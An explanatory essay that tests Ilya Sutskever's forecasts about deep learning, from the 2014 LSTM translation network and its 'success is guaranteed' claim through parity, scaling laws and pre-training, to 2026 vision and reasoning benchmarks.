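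Current AI models that handle both text and images still make visual mistakes that people rarely make. The 2024 benchmark BLINK collected tasks that its creators said people could solve "within a blink", such as judging which of two marked points is closer to the camera. People scored about 96% and the best model of the time scored 51%. Newer tests also find a gap. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains only visual questions that three people had each answered correctly, 2,876 in all. The best of eight models solved 65.6% of them within three tries, and no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. The researchers had removed questions that models already answered easily, so these scores exaggerate how far models lag behind people in general.

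*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) also used questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly. The five best of 18 models still got 96–98% right on a single try. On the original questions, before the researchers added variants, individual people got 91% right. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

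These failures are weaker evidence against Sutskever's claim than they seem, because people took a median of one minute on the exam's visual questions, about 600 times his limit. The gap between models and people is even wider in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), whose tasks include counting faces and separate regions in an image. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of them and people solved 96.1%. Tasks like these usually require people to look at several places in turn, so they fall outside the Deep Learning Hypothesis.

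They do count against the broader expectation that enough data and a large network would basically solve vision. Progress has been uneven. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that two models released in July 2026 beat the average young adult at that task, though no model had done so a month earlier.

### The forecast that more steps would be better

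Sutskever told Beyer in 2015 that models capable of more sequential computation "should be even more successful". This conclusion follows if depth gives networks their power by allowing more steps in sequence. He saw the beginning of such models in attention, a mechanism that lets a network select which parts of its input to use at each step. In his essay, he also called the Neural Turing Machine "a very important step". In this 2014 design from Google DeepMind, a network learns to read from and write to a separate memory.

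He was right about attention, though partly for a different reason. It is the central mechanism of the transformer, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that most large language models now use. But transformers became popular partly because they can process all the words of a training text at once, while earlier language networks read one word at a time. Sutskever also told Beyer that the kind of attention then in use was impractical for a 10,000-word document. Language models now routinely handle longer documents.

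The Neural Turing Machine did not become a standard design. Language models instead gained more steps of computation by writing out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Each new piece of text takes another pass through the whole network and is added to the input for the next pass, so a model with a fixed number of layers can carry out a much longer computation than one pass allows.

Kelly and colleagues measured how much written reasoning helps. They wrote four versions of each question and counted a model as reliable on that question only if it answered every version correctly on all four tries. Gemini 3.6 Flash met this standard on 8.0% of the question sets with no written reasoning and on 44.7% with a high level of reasoning. The benefit depended heavily on the task. Raising another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, from low to high reasoning effort increased its score from 55.1% to 97.5%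 on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Extra steps probably help little when the model has misread the image.

Reasoning models can now do work that takes people far longer than a tenth of a second. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the best public models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, which is about a million times as long. Larger networks and better training also contributed, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of extra steps. But the forecast has held up better than the figure of ten layers, and Sutskever made it when most of the successful networks he was describing still answered in a fixed number of steps.

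## The 2014 translation network and the claim that success is guaranteed

Image networks such as AlexNet take an input of fixed size, but sentences and their translations vary in length. In 2014 Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all at Google, built a network that could handle varying lengths and trained it to translate English into French. On Talking Machines (transcript published by Interconnects), Sutskever called the step from images to sentences "mainly a technicality", because the training method stayed the same. He ended his conference talk on the network by claiming that success is guaranteed, a claim that covered far more than translation.

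### How the network translates

A recurrent network takes in a sentence one word at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, its state, and computes a new state from the old one and the next word, using the same weights at every step. Long sentences make training difficult because an early word's influence is multiplied by those weights again and again, and tends to shrink toward zero or grow very large.

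The long short-term memory (LSTM), a design from 1997, reduces this problem. Each of its cells stores a number and changes it mainly by addition. Learned switches called gates control how much of the old number to keep, how much new information to add, and how much to pass on. A cell can therefore keep information from the start of a sentence until it is needed.

Sutskever and colleagues used two LSTMs, each with four layers of 1,000 cells. The first reads the English sentence from last word to first. Each cell ends up with two numbers, its memory and its output, so the sentence becomes 4 × 1,000 × 2 = 8,000 numbers, whatever its length. The second LSTM starts from those numbers and writes the French. At each step it gives a probability to each of 80,000 French words, and the word it picks becomes its next input. It stops when it picks a marker for the end of the sentence.

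The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its words:

p(y₁, …, y_T′ | x₁, …, x_T) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | v, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here the x's are the English words, the y's are the French words and the end marker, and v is the summary of 8,000 numbers. If the network gives "le" a probability of 0.5, then "chat" 0.8, "dort" 0.9 and the end marker 0.9, the translation "le chat dort" has a probability of about 0.32. Training adjusts the weights to make the human translations in the training data more probable. To translate a new sentence, the program extends several partial translations at once, up to twelve in the best runs, and drops the less probable ones at each step.

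The network had 384 million parameters, but 320 million of them were in tables holding 1,000 numbers for each word. The other 64 million were recurrent connections, about as many parameters as AlexNet had in total. Training took about ten days on eight GPUs and used 12 million sentence pairs containing 348 million French words. If each French word counts as one example, the network had 0.9 training examples per parameter, close to Sutskever's rule of thumb of one example per parameter.

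### A narrow win in 2014

The established method, phrase-based translation, collects short phrases and their likely translations from existing bilingual texts, then searches for the best way to combine and reorder them. Researchers compared systems by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation matches a human one. BLEU counts how many of the machine translation's sequences of one to four words also occur in the human version, and penalises translations that are too short. Even good translations score far below 100, because most sentences have many acceptable translations.

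| System, English to French | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One network, English in normal order | 26.2 |
| One network, English reversed | 30.6 |
| Phrase-based baseline | 33.3 |
| Five networks together, English reversed | 34.8 |
| Baseline's 1,000 best candidates, re-ranked with the five networks | 36.5 |
| Best rival system | 37.0 |

A single network scored below the baseline. Five together beat it by 1.5 points but were still 2.2 points behind the best rival. John Platt of Microsoft Research, who attended the conference, summarized the result fairly in *machine learning trends from nips 2014* (Platt, 2014), writing that the network did almost as well as the best translation system and was more general.

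The five networks were at a disadvantage because they could not write any word outside their list of 80,000. For example, the translation of a sentence about Ulrich Hackenberg, a board member at Audi, had "Ulrich" followed by a placeholder.

Reversing the English sentence helped more than anything else the team reported, raising a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6 (the paper's table gives 26.2 for the lower figure). In normal order, the first English word is a whole sentence away from the first French word. Reversing the English puts the first few words of both sentences close together, though the average distance between matching words stays the same. The team thought this gave training some easy connections to start from, but said they had no complete explanation.

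The reversal matters for the guarantee because it shows that a big network and a big dataset were not enough in 2014 without a trick that made the problem easier to learn. The versions with and without the reversal had the same size and the same data, but the one with it learned much better. Averaging five networks added about four points to the score of one. If it had added as much without the reversal, the team would have scored about 30, below the baseline.

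### The forecast of a good margin

In 2015 Sutskever told Simonite that deep learning should beat existing translation technology "by a good margin". A network he had built with Minh-Thang Luong and others in late 2014 had already scored 37.5, only half a point above the best rival. They had trained it to indicate which English word each placeholder stood for, so that a dictionary could supply the translation.

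The good margin came in 2016. Google's new translation system, which used deeper LSTMs and broke rare words into pieces, scored about 41 BLEU on the same test. Google's human raters also found 60% fewer errors on average than in its phrase-based system, though they judged simple, isolated sentences. In 2017 a single transformer network reached 41.8 after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs. Researchers compute BLEU in different ways. The best rival's score of 37.0, for example, was 35.8 on the competition's website. Small differences between these scores therefore mean little, but a lead of four points, backed by human raters, is a good margin.

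The forecast came true within about two years. General-purpose language models have since overtaken specialised translation systems. In the 2024 round of WMT, the annual translation competition that supplied the 2014 test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the best systems for most language pairs. The organisers still concluded that translation was not solved, so the results support the forecast more than they support the claim that success is guaranteed.

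### Which parts of the design lasted

Researchers replaced the fixed-size summary first. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio had already proposed an alternative in 2014. Their network kept a separate set of numbers for each English word and used attention to draw on the relevant ones while writing the translation. It scored 28.5 on the same test, lower than a single one of Sutskever's larger networks, but researchers soon added attention to bigger models. Reversing the input then became mostly unnecessary, because the network could use the numbers for any English word directly.

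Transformers replaced LSTMs but still use one of their ideas, adding each new result to a running total. In a December 2024 talk looking back on the work, transcribed in *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, Sutskever described an LSTM as a ResNet rotated by 90 degrees. An LSTM adds to its memory from one word to the next, while ResNet, the 2015 image network, adds to a running total from one layer to the next, as transformers also do.

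Sutskever's team put each layer of the LSTMs on its own GPU, a method called pipelining, and used four more GPUs for the large output layer. This made training more than three times faster than on one GPU. In 2024 Sutskever said pipelining is "not wise". That was too sweeping, since Meta used a form of it that year to train its largest Llama 3 model.

Sutskever reduced what remained to three points: a model that predicts the next word, a large network and a large dataset. Large language models still have all three. He also claimed that the 2014 network was the first of its kind whose builders really believed that good enough prediction would give them whatever they wanted. He was recalling this ten years later, and "Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks" makes no such claim about tasks beyond mapping one sequence to another.

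### The guarantee and its conditions

The wording of the guarantee comes from the 2024 talk, in which Sutskever showed his old closing slide again, and from course slides based on his. In the talk, he read out that with a very big dataset and a very big neural network, "success is guaranteed". Guerzhoy (2016), in *Overview*, gives a longer version for students in Toronto, in which the network, the set of labelled examples and the money for GPUs must all be large enough. The version Sutskever read out omits the word "labelled", which makes the claim sound closer to modern language models than it was.

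The paper makes a claim almost as strong, and this one certainly dates from 2014. Sutskever and colleagues wrote that if a good setting of the parameters exists, and the labelled data has enough information to specify it, "supervised backpropagation will find these parameters and solve the problem". This is the three-step argument without its hedges. They supported the first assumption with the speed of human perception, but that fits their own task poorly, since few people can translate a long sentence in a fraction of a second.

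Sutskever was more careful in 2015. On Talking Machines he said there were "no mathematical guarantees whatsoever" that training would succeed, only the empirical fact that it did. In his essay, he concluded that the best network will solve the problem "or at least come close to solving it". He also admitted that nobody can tell in advance whether a deep network can solve a given problem unless a similar problem has already been solved, which is hard to reconcile with a guarantee of success.

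Sutskever told Beyer that a big network with a lot of data might not solve a problem perfectly but would "definitely" do better than anything without deep learning. This version of his claim is the easiest to test because it compares deep learning with other methods, and deep learning did do better in translation.

### Why parity breaks the guarantee

Sutskever's own parity experiment is a counterexample to the strong version of the claim, because his networks learned the task for 29 bits but never for 31.

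A small network can compute the parity of 31 bits exactly. It needs 31 hidden neurons. The first fires if the string has at least one 1, the second if it has at least two, and so on. The output neuron adds the first, subtracts the second, adds the third and keeps alternating. With five ones, the first five neurons fire and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means odd. With four ones, the sum is 0. This network has about a thousand parameters.

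There was also enough data. A computer can automatically label any of the roughly two billion strings of 31 bits, and by the counting argument in Sutskever's essay, about 33,000 examples would be enough for a network of this size. Yet training did not find the solution, even though one existed.

Sutskever wondered whether larger starting weights would have helped with learning parity for more than 30 bits, and he did not claim that it was impossible. Later theory suggests that a closely related task, parity over an unknown selection of the bits, really is difficult. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that the gradient for this task is nearly the same whichever selection is correct, so it gives gradient descent almost no information about which one to learn.

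The gap between what a network can represent and what it can learn also appears on practical data. This matters because parity is an artificial problem, and the essay limited its claim about learning to problems "that occur in practice". Platt described a result by Jimmy Ba and Rich Caruana from the same 2014 conference, in which a shallow network could learn to imitate a trained deep network but could not learn the same function directly from the original data. The right weights therefore existed for the shallow network, but training on the original data did not find them.

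Parity also becomes easy to learn if the training examples show the running answer after each bit. The network then only has to learn to combine the last answer with the next bit, and gradient descent gets a useful signal from each intermediate step. Language models that write out their reasoning can use the same approach.

### What scaling laws add

Sutskever said in 2024 that his closing slide was arguably the beginning of the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger networks with more data keep getting better. Researchers later expressed this idea as scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experimental results. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that error fell smoothly as training sets grew, in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI extended this work to the size of language models and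 the computation used to train them.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so L is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Multiplying both N and D by ten takes about 100 times as much computation and lowers the error to about 1.81. This reduces the model's uncertainty from the equivalent of choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens to choosing among 6.1. A 2024 reanalysis by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found somewhat different constants, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern of slow, predictable improvement is not in doubt.

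This claim is different from the guarantee and much better supported. The formula describes average error over ordinary text, and solving a task may depend on a few tokens that barely affect that average. The error it predicts never falls below 1.69 at any scale. The formula also comes from experiments on particular kinds of data, so it does not apply to a problem like parity, where the error can stay at the level of guessing however much data there is.

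Small improvements can still matter a great deal. A model that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake in 37% of attempts, but at 99.9% per step it does so in 90%. A scaling law for average error therefore can't be used to predict which tasks a larger model will solve, as Sutskever had conceded about deep networks in 2015.

### The data that scaled had no labels

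The guarantee depended on labelled data, and Sutskever expected little from unlabelled data in the short run. He called learning from unlabelled data, or unsupervised learning, "completely mysterious", and told Beyer in 2015 that he couldn't even say what people wanted from it.

Sutskever had already worked on the method that succeeded. In 2011 he, Martens and Hinton trained a recurrent network to predict the next character of ordinary text, using Martens's optimizer and eight GPUs for five days. The network learned to produce text with real words and some grammar. In 2018 he and three other OpenAI researchers built the first GPT model. They pre-trained it to predict the next word in thousands of unpublished books, then adapted it to particular tasks. GPT-2 and GPT-3 used pre-training on a much larger scale.

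In one sense, pre-training fits what Sutskever said in 2014. Each next word serves as the label for the words before it, so nobody has to label the text, and the training procedure is the one he had used for translation. In 2015 he did not foresee that a network trained this way would also learn to answer questions, summarise and translate without labelled examples of those tasks.

Sutskever told Beyer that the explanation of unsupervised learning was "right under our noses", and that progress on it would bring an "unimaginable explosion of new applications". Both remarks have held up well, but he was wrong to treat the supervised recipe as the one that was ready to scale.

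### Sutskever's revisions in 2024 and 2025

In the December 2024 talk, Sutskever said that one could argue, "if one is charitable", that the guarantee had described the decade since. But pre-training "as we know it will unquestionably end", he said, because computing power keeps growing and data does not: "we have but one internet". The guarantee had required a large enough dataset, and he now doubted that one would remain available. As possible successors to pre-training he mentioned agents, synthetic data (training data that models generate) and more computation when a model answers.

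In November 2025 he went further. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was returning to research, "just with big computers". He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, mainly because models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at it, but has a worse career than a talented student who practises for 100 hours.

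He still believed that neural networks could do almost anything. When Patel suggested that one kind of training signal might be too hard to learn, Sutskever replied that this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". But he no longer thought that scaling up the existing recipe would be enough.

Progress in 2026 supports the 2024 talk better than the more pessimistic parts of the interview. Laboratories still pre-train their models, but much of the recent improvement has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and from written reasoning, a form of the extra computation he had listed. In 2025 he gave the example of a programming assistant that fixes one bug by bringing back another to show the models' weakness. A year later, the best public models could often finish software tasks that take skilled people many hours, according to METR's figures. His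 concern about generalisation has more support. Gemini 3.6 Flash, even with a high level of reasoning, was reliable on fewer than half of the easy question sets that Kelly and colleagues gave it.

None of this shows what a hundredfold increase in pre-training alone would do, because laboratories have changed several things at once. There is no evidence yet from Sutskever's own company, Safe Superintelligence. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reported, amid rumours of a first model, that the company had published no research by late August 2026. It had raised $7 billion by then, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).
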